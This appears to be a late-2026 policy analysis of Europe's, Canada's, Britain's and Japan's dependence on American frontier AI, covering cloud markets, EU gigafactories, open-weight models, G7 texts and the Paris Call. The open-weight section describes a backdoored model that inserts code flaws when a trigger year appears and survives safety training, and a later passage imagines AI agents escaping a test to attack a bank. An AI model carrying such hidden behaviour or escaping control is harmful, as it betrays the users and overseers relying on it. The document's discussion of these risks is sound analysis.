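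Washington objects partly to keep its hacking tests secret and partly for political reasons. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further. An administration that considers the European rules unfair has little reason to accept European test results in the United States.

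Britain could gain by supplying test results to Brussels, because AISI already works with American developers. But companies give AISI access knowing that it cannot punish them. If its findings could lead to a European fine or recall, some might offer less access, and AISI could not force them to offer more.

Mensch of the French developer Mistral has warned that American companies want to own the standards. Recognising American tests could give them that control even if no American body had formal authority. Recognition would have to be mutual, so that an evaluation in Paris also helped Mistral in the United States.

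Repeating tests of a model's safeguards also has some value, because another team may think of a new attack, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Repeating measurements of what a model can do without safeguards is less useful, provided that the first team did the work well and shared its records. Governments could therefore start by recognising each other's capability measurements while still trying to break the safeguards themselves.

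Even then, accepting a test result would not require anyone to accept the decision that follows. A European government that had recognised the American tests of Fable 5 would have lost access to the model at the same time as one that had not.

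## How far Europe can reduce its dependence on American AI

The June order covered only two models, and a wider cut-off would do far more damage. Europe could protect its most sensitive cloud services within a few years, at a cost its governments can afford, but it has no comparable way to replace the strongest American models soon.

The EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), published on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. That figure covers all foreign suppliers, not just American ones. Dependence on American AI varies considerably between cloud services, chips, models and applications.

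### Cloud services, chips, models and applications

European providers held 29 percent of the European cloud market in 2017 and 15 percent in 2022, and their share has barely moved since, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have about 2 percent each. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) estimates that European providers more than tripled their local revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took most of the growth.

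Amazon's cloud has more than 200 services, while the French providers OVHcloud and Scaleway have about 80 each. A customer that leaves Amazon may therefore need several European suppliers. Leaving is also expensive, because providers charge for moving data out and staff have often trained on one company's tools. The American companies recruit customers early, with Amazon offering start-ups up to $100,000 of free use and Microsoft up to $150,000.

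The EU has 9 percent of the world semiconductor market and aims for 20 percent by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s 2026 State of the Digital Decade report highlights progress*, a summary of the Commission's yearly review. Little of that 9 percent is processors for AI data centres. The EU also has about 20 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, against 42 percent for the United States, whose economy is of similar size. Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for 65 percent of European data-centre demand by 2028, according to the forecast the Commission uses, so a growing share of Europe's capacity will serve American companies.

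Europe's position is weakest in frontier models. The Commission expects American dominance to continue, with China catching up and European providers "struggling to work at the frontier". Europe does better in applications. SAP, for example, had almost half of the specialised market for travel and expense software in 2023. But European applications can still depend on American technology for nearly everything underneath them.

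Lovable, a Swedish app builder that runs on models from Anthropic and Google, shows how a European company can depend on American AI. It started in Stockholm in 2023 and has raised $540 million. On 4 June, eight days before the order to Anthropic, it announced a partnership that should increase its use of Google's cloud fivefold, Kaltheuner and Saari report. CapitalG, Google's growth investment arm, led Lovable's latest funding round. Google supplies some of Lovable's models, hosts its service, owns part of the company and sells applications of its own.

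Lovable's suppliers set most of the cost of each request, so they can reduce its profits without cutting off its access. It could switch to open-weight models, but Kaltheuner and Saari warn that leaving a supplier is hard, often by design. Lovable also has 54 investors, mostly venture capital firms, which usually want to sell their shares within several years. If they sold to an American supplier, Sweden would lose the company.

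Still, the arrangement gave Lovable the best available models without the expense of building its own, and a rule forcing it to use European ones in 2023 might have ended the business. Having two suppliers also protects it from an order like the one in June, which covered one company's models, but much less from an order covering all American frontier models.

### Moving public services to European clouds

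The Commission's targets for 2035 are for European providers to double their share of the cloud market to 30 percent and for every highly critical public service to run on a sovereign cloud.

The market target looks unrealistic. The Commission's scenarios for 2035 put the European share at 10, 15 or 17 percent, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. These scenarios seem to leave out the proposed CADA, in which case the law would have to produce most of the increase. Public purchasing alone is unlikely to do that, since American companies could still meet the requirements for most public contracts. The Commission estimates, from talks with three public authorities, that 70 percent of uses need only the lowest level of sovereignty and 20 percent the next.

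The target for critical services is much more achievable, because the other two levels cover about 10 percent of uses. A medium-sized town would pay €4.7 million to €6 million over five years to move about 30 percent of its systems. Across the EU, moving systems would cost between €620 million and €4 billion over three years from 2030. These estimates need some caution, because the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, gave a negative opinion even at the second review, in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

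Price may be less of an obstacle than critics suggest. The consultancy BCG found that American providers charge 10 to 30 percent more for their sovereign clouds than for their ordinary ones. In tenders the Commission saw in confidence, prices for the same level of sovereign service ranged from 12 percent above to 10 percent below.

Fully moving a police database or a tax system off an American provider protects it against American sanctions, demands for data and sudden shutdowns. It also gives the customer some protection against price rises. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software divides one physical server into many virtual ones, European users reported increases of 800 to 1,500 percent. Moving these systems does not help a hospital that needs a frontier model. The best sign of progress before 2035 would be how many critical systems authorities have transferred,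 and whether those systems keep working when engineers disconnect the old provider.

### The seven gigafactories

The EU's largest attempt to add AI computing power is its programme of up to seven AI gigafactories. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys supercomputers, opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026. Governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion more.

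Press reports often say each site will have at least 100,000 processors, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that this minimum applies to only three of the seven. The minimum is also counted in Nvidia's older H100 chips, and 100,000 of those equal about 29,000 of the newer B300s by the processing measure in American export rules. The figures below come from EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a briefing for bidders held before the call opened, which described the details as preliminary.

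| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | All seven together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening (H100 equivalent) | 25,000 each | 40,000 each | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 each | 100,000 each | 600,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| EU money planned for the expansion | €400 million each | €800 million each | €4 billion |

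National governments are supposed to match the EU's money. Only the EU's first €1 billion is secure, because the rest depends on a post-2027 budget that member states have not agreed on. The public share is a promise to buy computing time, and a consortium receives nothing until its site passes an acceptance test. Private investors therefore have to pay for the building and the first chips without knowing whether the money for the expansion will arrive.

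The €30 billion programme is small next to the spending of one American company. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $24 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would spend as much as the entire programme in a little over four months. American spending has grown since, and Europe will spread its money over several years. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in that quarter, according to the Commission, and this figure excludes servers. OVHcloud invested €361 million in its whole financial year.

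The schedule has slipped repeatedly. The EU first aimed to hold the competition in late 2025. The deadline for large sites has moved from 12 November to 3 December and then to 30 December 2026, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). Bidders for medium sites have until 4 February 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their budgets. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the sites running within 18 months, in the second half of 2028. The expansion could take another year.

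The Commission's Henna Virkkunen called the first delay "very regrettable" but pointed to strong interest. The Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Those proposals came in 2025, before companies had to commit any money. Telecoms companies including Telefónica, Orange and Telia are still preparing bids, but Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

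Bidders worry mainly about demand. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that industry experts told the news site Reporter very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender asks for an even split between training models and running them, but the experts put current demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent running. An empty data centre would give Europe little independence. A gigafactory could fill its capacity by renting to American cloud companies, which the briefing allows as "anchor customers" with control over their own share, but Europe would then be subsidising more of the American-controlled capacity it already has.

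The first chips will also be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia obtain hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bidders must consider European chips, mainly for the expansion, but don't have to use them. Installed chips keep working, so a gigafactory would protect its users from losing rented computing power, but Washington could still block the deliveries needed to expand a site from 40,000 chips to 100,000.

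### What more chips would do for Mistral

Mistral is the obvious customer for such a site, and it has warned that a shortage of data-centre capacity could hold back AI in Europe. It said it trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The same announcement placed the model sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. It also ranked behind the closed American leaders. The ranking is a year old and measures which answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence of how well a model can find software flaws or work alone for hours, the abilities that made governments worry about Mythos.

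A large gigafactory would open with more than 13 times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 3. But Mistral would have to share it, and American developers are also adding computing power. A fully expanded European site would have a little over a third of the computing power that BIS, in the Diffusion Rule, expected a cluster one generation behind the frontier to have by the end of 2026. Europe would not have such a site before 2029.

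Europe might close the gap if its researchers found a much cheaper way to train models, as DeepSeek did for a time. A gigafactory would help them test new methods. The programme gives them a better chance of building competitive smaller and specialised models than of replacing Mythos. A European model would be convincing evidence of progress if it were trained on a European site and came within a few months of the American leaders on tests its maker did not choose. Long contracts between the consortia and European developers, signed before construction starts, would be an earlier sign.

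### Open-weight models

Europe can get a strong model much sooner by downloading one than by building one. In an opinion article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai called open weights the cheapest tool for sovereignty. They pointed to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. A European organisation can run it on its own hardware, under European law, and nobody abroad can withdraw it.

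The researchers would clearly benefit if Europe used Chinese technology, but they are right about withdrawal. Kimi K2.7, an earlier model in the series, also matched Fable 5 on the tasks Anthropic tested in June. Caffarra of the EuroStack foundation argues that open-weight models have significantly narrowed the gap with the leading American models.

Kimi K3 is free to download but not to run. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, so an operator needs at least ten B300 chips to hold it in fast memory, and more to serve many users at once. Engineers can halve the memory needed by storing the parameters less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. A large bank could afford such a system, but a town hall would have to rent one from a cloud provider, which could itself be American. The chips would probably be American in either case.

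Downloading a model's weights does not guarantee access to the next version. Moonshot could decide to keep its next model private, or Beijing could order it to. Europe would still have the old model, which might summarise documents well for years but would soon be of little use against attackers with newer tools.

Inspection cannot remove every risk from a model that somebody else trained. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A defence ministry would have reason to hesitate over a Moonshot model even if it did not believe that Moonshot had done this. The risk is smaller for a system that sorts invoices on a closed network than for one that writes software for a power grid. A Mistral model would be easier to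 trust but, based on last year's ranking, somewhat weaker.

Open-weight models work best as a backup for American ones. An organisation that has tested a model, stored a copy and reserved the hardware could switch to it in days. One that started preparing only after losing access to American models might need months to adapt its software and satisfy its own security staff. A hospital could run its AI services on an open-weight model for a week to learn which tasks got worse and by how much. Regular drills of this kind in banks, hospitals and ministries would be better evidence of resilience than European download counts.

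### Bargaining with machines, sites and data

Some Europeans would rather bargain for access to American models than do without them. The scenario *Europe 2031* describes Europe losing access to frontier models and being economically ruined within five years. To prevent this, it proposes giving American cloud companies energy and faster permits for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. This summary relies on *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), which strongly opposes the proposal.

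American companies want data centre sites in Europe, but sites with enough power are scarce. Vacancy rates at data centres in Europe's main markets are at a record low of 7.4 percent, and Dublin's refusal to connect new data centres to its overloaded grid has reportedly stalled €8 billion to €10 billion of investment, according to the Commission. Portugal's government has promised its gigafactory bid a connection that could draw roughly 4 percent of the country's average electricity use. A government that can offer such a connection can use it to bargain with American companies.

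In another version of the bargain, American companies would supply the models, European manufacturers would supply factories, data and industrial knowledge, and the two would share the profits. Caffarra thinks this version is worse. A model that helps operate a factory needs the company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and correspondence, and would probably run on computers that an American provider controls. Once a manufacturer has rebuilt its operations around one supplier's model, it can no longer threaten to leave, so the supplier can raise its price. Caffarra doubts that any contract would hold for long as circumstances changed. She compares the arrangement to app stores, which developers joined expecting fair terms and then could not do without.

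Caffarra's argument is strongest for data, because a manufacturer cannot take back what a supplier has learned. It is weaker for data centres. An American company that has spent billions on a site near Madrid cannot move it, so the Spanish government's bargaining position improves once the site is built. Spain could still lose that advantage by signing away its powers in advance. Caffarra also leads a group of European suppliers that would lose business under such a bargain. Her objection would apply to a European supplier too, if a factory could not leave it.

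A cautious manufacturer could get most of the benefit with less risk by keeping its data on its own servers, connecting the model through software that works with several suppliers, and testing a replacement every year. This would cost more, and the strongest closed models might not be available on those terms.

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is Europe's strongest bargaining tool, but a Dutch refusal to ship new machines would take months or years to reduce the supply of AI chips, because chipmakers would keep using the ones they have. It would also hurt Taiwan first. Washington could respond by blocking exports of the light sources for these machines, which ASML makes in San Diego. The Netherlands would bear most of the losses from a threat made on behalf of all 27 EU members.

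Europe therefore could not use ASML to reverse a sudden cut-off in time to help its hospitals. It could use ASML in slower negotiations, where both sides want a stable arrangement and each knows what the other could withhold. These talks would cost little money at first, and governments could begin them at once. They would be working if an American official agreed, in return for something specific, to limit Washington's power to cut off Europe. If they produced only more American data centres, Europe would still have no promise of access.

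### What would make an American promise credible

American companies cannot make commitments on behalf of their government. A Microsoft representative, under oath before the French Senate, could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities. The letters of intent for the gigafactories have the same weakness, since Nvidia cannot promise that the Commerce Department will license its chips for export.

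A promise from the White House would be better but could still be withdrawn. Lutnick, for example, kept the right to reimpose the June controls. ECFR points out that the Supreme Court has made it harder for lower courts to block presidential orders. European users who sued might therefore win only after the damage was done.

An American promise not to cut off allies is credible when breaking it would be slow, public or damaging to the United States. Congress could slow the process by requiring the Commerce Department to give notice before it cuts off an allied country. With 90 days' notice instead of the 90 minutes that Anthropic had, a hospital network in Lyon would have time to move to an open-weight model. The law could also require officials to show their evidence to a court or to a panel that included the ally. A later Congress could repeal the law, and a president could look for another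 power to use, but both would have to act publicly.

Europe could also hold a backup that would keep working if a promise of access were broken. For example, an American developer could place a copy of a model's weights in a secure European data centre, where a joint American and European team would run it for hospitals and power companies during a dispute. Banks already use a similar arrangement for ordinary software, in which a third party keeps the source code in case the supplier fails. Washington would probably have to license the transfer beforehand, the developer would worry about theft, and the copy would go out of date. Even so, the copy would protect critical services better than a written assurance.

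Washington could keep a narrow promise more easily than a broad one. No president is likely to guarantee Europeans every future model on the day of its release, but Washington might agree to keep models already on sale available to a published list of critical services unless there is evidence of misuse. That promise would have covered the customers that mattered most in June, but not companies like Lovable, which would need a wider list.

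Europe would have to make concessions in return for any American promise. Washington would probably ask for checks on customers and stricter rules against diversion to China, and it might ask Brussels to weaken its digital laws. Weakening those laws would be a bad trade unless the promise was hard for the next administration to drop. The two sides could agree on a political statement in weeks, but a law would take much longer.

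The first real evidence of whether Washington has changed its approach since June will come when it next decides that a model is too dangerous to leave on sale. Another private letter covering every country would show that it had not. If the order exempted a published list of allies, or gave them time to prepare, Europe would have a reason to rely on American models for more of its critical work.

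## Canada, Britain and Japan, and what the G7 has agreed

Canada, Britain and Japan would all want to be on a published list of exempt allies. They lost access to Anthropic's models in June along with the EU, and none of them has a law like the AI Act that can compel an American developer to open a model to inspection. Each government has borrowed from more than one of the three positions.

### Canada

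Prime Minister Mark Carney published Canada's national AI strategy on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump's executive order on frontier models and one day after the European Commission's sovereignty package. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) describes the strategy as combining public investment in Canadian AI infrastructure with closer international alliances. It calls Carney the "poster child" of a movement of "middle powers", countries that want to depend less on the United States and China and hope to gain influence by working together.

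Thirteen days later, he reportedly agreed at Évian that the United States could lead a coalition. The report rests on unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC, and his office did not respond to requests for comment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*. The two positions are compatible, because Canada could accept American leadership on testing rules and still pay for its own data centres, so that a dispute with Washington would not shut down its public services. Canada also has a developer, Cohere, to promote. Cohere's Aidan Gomez said at the lunch that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable, Newsday reported.

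By September the Canadian government was also working on a body closer to Altman's forum. Carney said it would make sense to create an AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Evan Solomon, his AI minister, called it a "technology stability board" and discussed it with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release to check that they are "aligned", meaning they do what they are supposed to do.

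That body would be more powerful than Carney's model, the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine banks itself. A board that tested models before release would need its own experts and access to unreleased American models, and no government has explained how the board would get that access. When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading the effort, he said it was "advocating alongside our partners". He pointed instead to proposed Canadian rules on chatbots and to a $150 million investment in the safety research of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026).

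Canada has also supported a plan for a regulator under the United Nations, which Finland and Norway proposed in a declaration launched on 21 September. Canada was among the first of more than 20 countries to sign, along with Germany, Spain and Australia. France, Britain and the United States had not signed by 23 September, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

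An American-led coalition, a G7 board and a UN regulator could not all make the final decision about the same model. Canada may not need to choose yet, because none of them exists and signing a declaration commits it to little. Its relations with Washington have worsened since Évian. Canada pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August, and Trump responded by trying to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America". Carney's reported remark from June is therefore weak evidence of what he would accept now.

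### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain's security institute tests American models with the companies' consent, so the British government has more to lose than most from a quarrel with Washington. Even so, it has adopted some of the language of sovereignty. In June, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI compute and that Britain "must gain greater sovereign control" over the technology. She promised more support for British companies in areas such as life sciences and AI hardware, and said sovereignty did not mean isolationism (Kendall, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*).

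Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, announced an AI partnership with the United States on 22 September to protect critical infrastructure. In the same speech he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China, Russia and India as well as the G7 countries. He presented Britain as an honest broker in a divided world. He recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis to write principles that each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

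Burnham gave the plan a name on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails":

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
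- **Disclosure:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Outside checks:** independent experts can examine whether developers are managing those risks.
- **Benefit:** developers build AI for science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact would apply to AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, a danger that has grown this year. Burnham relied on a letter in which AISI staff wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

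That finding makes the guardrail on control the hardest to apply. An inspector can check whether a company reported an incident, but AISI's letter implies that nobody can yet certify that a much stronger model would stay under control. Governments could write the guardrails for disclosure and outside checks into law much sooner. Britain has not done so, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

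None of the four guardrails concerns access, so a country could sign the compact, follow it fully and still suddenly lose access to an American model. Britain could negotiate continued access through its separate partnership with Washington, but a G20 agreement on safety would not provide it.

Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries, and the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This is probably Britain's best way to influence the rules. The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A government that can't afford its own testers may well adopt standards from an institute that will also help it apply them.

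### Japan

Japan prefers to improve the voluntary channels it already has. On 20 October, internal affairs minister Hisayuki Fujii defended the Hiroshima AI Process to the other G7 ministers as a common foundation for governing AI, while accepting that it must respond quickly to new risks. He offered to cooperate with the G7 and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information, to spread the G7's values through the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, and to develop trustworthy AI with like-minded and developing countries, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026). 春夏冬, a Japanese editor, worked from the ministry's provisional translation of the meeting's statement.

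The Friends Group consists of governments that support the process. It had 66 members in March, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and 70 by August. This reach helps Japan because a Kenyan or Vietnamese official who adopts the process's terms is less likely to adopt China's. But the number of Japanese organisations reporting under the process stayed at seven in the second round, while total participation rose.

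Japan also has a bureaucratic interest in using existing channels. 春夏冬 points out that governments would have to argue over the design and leadership of a new G7 body, whereas Japan can bring a framework it already runs to any arrangement that uses existing channels.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took a similar line on 9 November at an AI safety meeting that Macron convened. She asked for more exchanges between countries on assessing risks and offered the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute. She also stressed that countries might oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). That would let Japan cooperate with Washington and Brussels without adopting the rules of either. Japan also belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement for chips, while it defends a multilateral arrangement for safety reporting.

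### The G7 texts of May, June and October

The G7 produced three texts on AI in 2026 that are relevant to these disputes, and their wording is weaker than in most of the speeches. In the table, "option" means something that governments discussed but did not adopt.

| Text | Agreed | Only an option | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital ministers' declaration, 29 May | Talks to make risk assessments easier to compare; support for the revised Hiroshima reports | No new body under discussion | Access to models, a common testing standard, loss of control |
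| Leaders' statement, 17 June | Finance ministers to discuss AI; cyber experts to share information | The trusted partners scheme and Macron's platform, both discussed at the summit | Access to models, standards for testing them |
| Chair's statement, 20 October | Closer cooperation on risks and incidents, through existing bodies | A high-level group; common methods for assessing risks | Binding duties and any decision to create a new body |

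In May, the G7 ministers gave much of their attention to subjects other than AI. The UK government's announcement, *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026), put child protection ahead of AI. The ministers listed design flaws, security weaknesses and misuse in cyberattacks or weapons development as risks of AI, but their text does not use the word "frontier" (G7, 2026).

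Their main new commitment was to begin talks with the OECD and the international testing network to improve the "mutual understanding and comparability" of risk assessment frameworks. Comparable frameworks would help a company show Japanese officials which parts of its European safety report answer their questions. Each government would still keep its own rules and decide whether to accept the answers.

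In June, five days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, the G7 leaders called on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions". The call appeared in their growth statement, outside the paragraph on AI, and concerned energy and other commodities, so a European government could quote it against Washington only out of context. The leaders also promised to work on reducing "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies and on the risk of "technology leakage". The first promise suits Europeans who worry about American suppliers, and the second suits Americans who worry that their technology will reach China through allies.

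Bitter quotes a stronger commitment from the summit, to "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies". It does not appear in the growth statement, and the leaders created no body to carry it out. The instruction to finance ministers has had a more practical result. After they met in Bangkok on 15 October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 planned tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that the G7 had set no date.

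G7 ministers missed Macron's September date for the platform on common standards. Solomon spoke to his counterparts that month, but the digital ministers did not hold a formal meeting until 20 October, which was online, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. They did not announce a platform.

In October, the ministers discussed frontier models much more directly than in May. They named loss of control as a risk and talked about measures developers could take at every stage, including before a model reaches the market. They agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks, and discussed how to report and respond quickly to cyberattacks that involve advanced AI.

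The meeting produced a chair's statement, which is the host's account of what took place. France, as chair, gave its own view that the risks of frontier models are "inherently global" and did not attribute that view to all the members. Cooperation with developers would be voluntary, and 春夏冬 does not report anything in the statement about access to American models.

The high-level group would address a weakness in how the G7 works. Four groups now handle parts of the problem: one for digital policy, one for national cybersecurity agencies, one for financial regulators' cyber experts, and one for foreign ministries. If AI agents escaped from a test in California and attacked a Canadian bank, all four might have to act, and the high-level group could coordinate them. The members considered creating the group as one of several options but did not decide to do so.

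### The Paris Call

France obtained firmer commitments by going outside the G7. On 9 November Macron gathered about 50 participants, including the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan and the American Treasury secretary, with some joining by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call, a declaration that governments, companies and civil society groups could sign.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

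Canada and France were the only G7 countries to sign that day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists the governments of Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed too, although the US government did not. Google was not on the list, which remains open to new signatories.

The signatories adopted, almost word for word, the passage on global risks that France had presented as its own view in October. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That promise may explain Japan's absence, since Takaichi insists on different national approaches. It requires little of OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, which has no compulsory federal standard for their models. Libnanews notes that the French announcement included no timetable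 or penalties. Burnham took part in the meeting but continued to pursue an agreement through the G20.

### Who learned of the cryptographic weaknesses

A discovery announced in December tests how much Washington shares with its allies when no sale is involved. OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps bank payments, passwords and private messages secret. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

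The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no other government in their statement. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long Washington knew before anyone else.

American agencies made the problem public on 2 December, when they called for faster upgrades. The NSA warned that week of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Every allied government could have learned of it then, but no public record shows which, if any, learned earlier.

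The best evidence of earlier sharing concerns Britain. That same week, its cybersecurity agency explained that the unpublished discoveries were separate from the cryptography papers Anthropic had just released, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). British officials therefore knew enough to tell the two apart, but they may have received a private briefing weeks earlier or only a few days earlier.

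Britain and Canada share signals intelligence with the United States, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance, so the NSA had a secure and familiar way to warn them. Japan, France, Germany and Italy are not members. If Washington used only that channel, Britain and Canada were the only ones among its G7 partners that could start preparing early. The G7's cybersecurity working group, which was studying post-quantum cryptography this year, was another possible channel, but no G7 government has said that it used the group to pass on a warning.

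There is a good argument for keeping such a discovery to a small group. Nobody can fix a mathematical weakness with a quick software update, and every additional government that knows about it makes a leak more likely. Another country's intelligence service might also try to exploit it. But Japanese banks and Canadian ministries rely on the same kinds of encryption, which take a long time to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic are now rushing to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Even without the technical details, allies could have used a few weeks' extra notice to find their most exposed systems.

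The reporting rules that the G7 discussed in October might not have helped, because they concerned attacks and other incidents, and a laboratory that finds a weakness before anyone exploits it has not had an incident. An agreement among allies would need separate rules for dangerous discoveries, including how soon a government must pass on a warning and how much it may hold back.

The American government may also try to control what its companies investigate. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to questions, and the companies appeared to confirm that they were continuing their tests, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

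### Two presidencies in 2027

France's year as chair of the G7 ends this month. In 2027 the United States will chair the G7 and Britain the G20. Neither chair can impose a decision, but each will choose the guests, host the meetings and prepare the first drafts. Macron used these powers to bring the company heads to Évian and put frontier models on the ministers' agenda in October.

Trump will therefore have a large say in whether the G7 returns to the high-level group. He has attributed growing calls for AI regulation to a conspiracy, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His administration has shown more interest in alliances on chips, supply chains and exports, and could use its G7 presidency to promote those. It could also give Amodei and Hassabis the American-led standards effort they asked for, if Trump saw it as a way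 to keep allies from writing their own rules.

Burnham's group, the G20, includes China, so the Manchester Compact could include the government that oversees the main Chinese developers, which no G7 agreement can do. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so China, Russia and the United States would all have to accept the text. Western governments would also be reluctant to share details of software flaws or model weaknesses with a group that includes China and Russia. The compact is therefore more likely to contain general principles, while allies exchange detailed warnings among themselves.

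The other members could go ahead without Washington, as the remaining G20 leaders did when they adopted a declaration at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 despite a US boycott. But no government in such a compact would have direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Burnham still has some chance of winning the companies' support, since two of the three have already signed the Paris Call, but a voluntary promise would not protect them if the Commerce Department ordered them to do otherwise.

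The first test will come when the United States hosts the G20 in Miami, before Britain takes over. If American officials agree to discuss AISI's proposed standards there, Burnham will have almost a year to turn them into an agreement. If they refuse, he will have to choose between spending that year trying to persuade Washington and building a compact without it. Japan's Hiroshima reports would continue either way, because the OECD runs them and does not need a new mandate each time the G7 chair changes.
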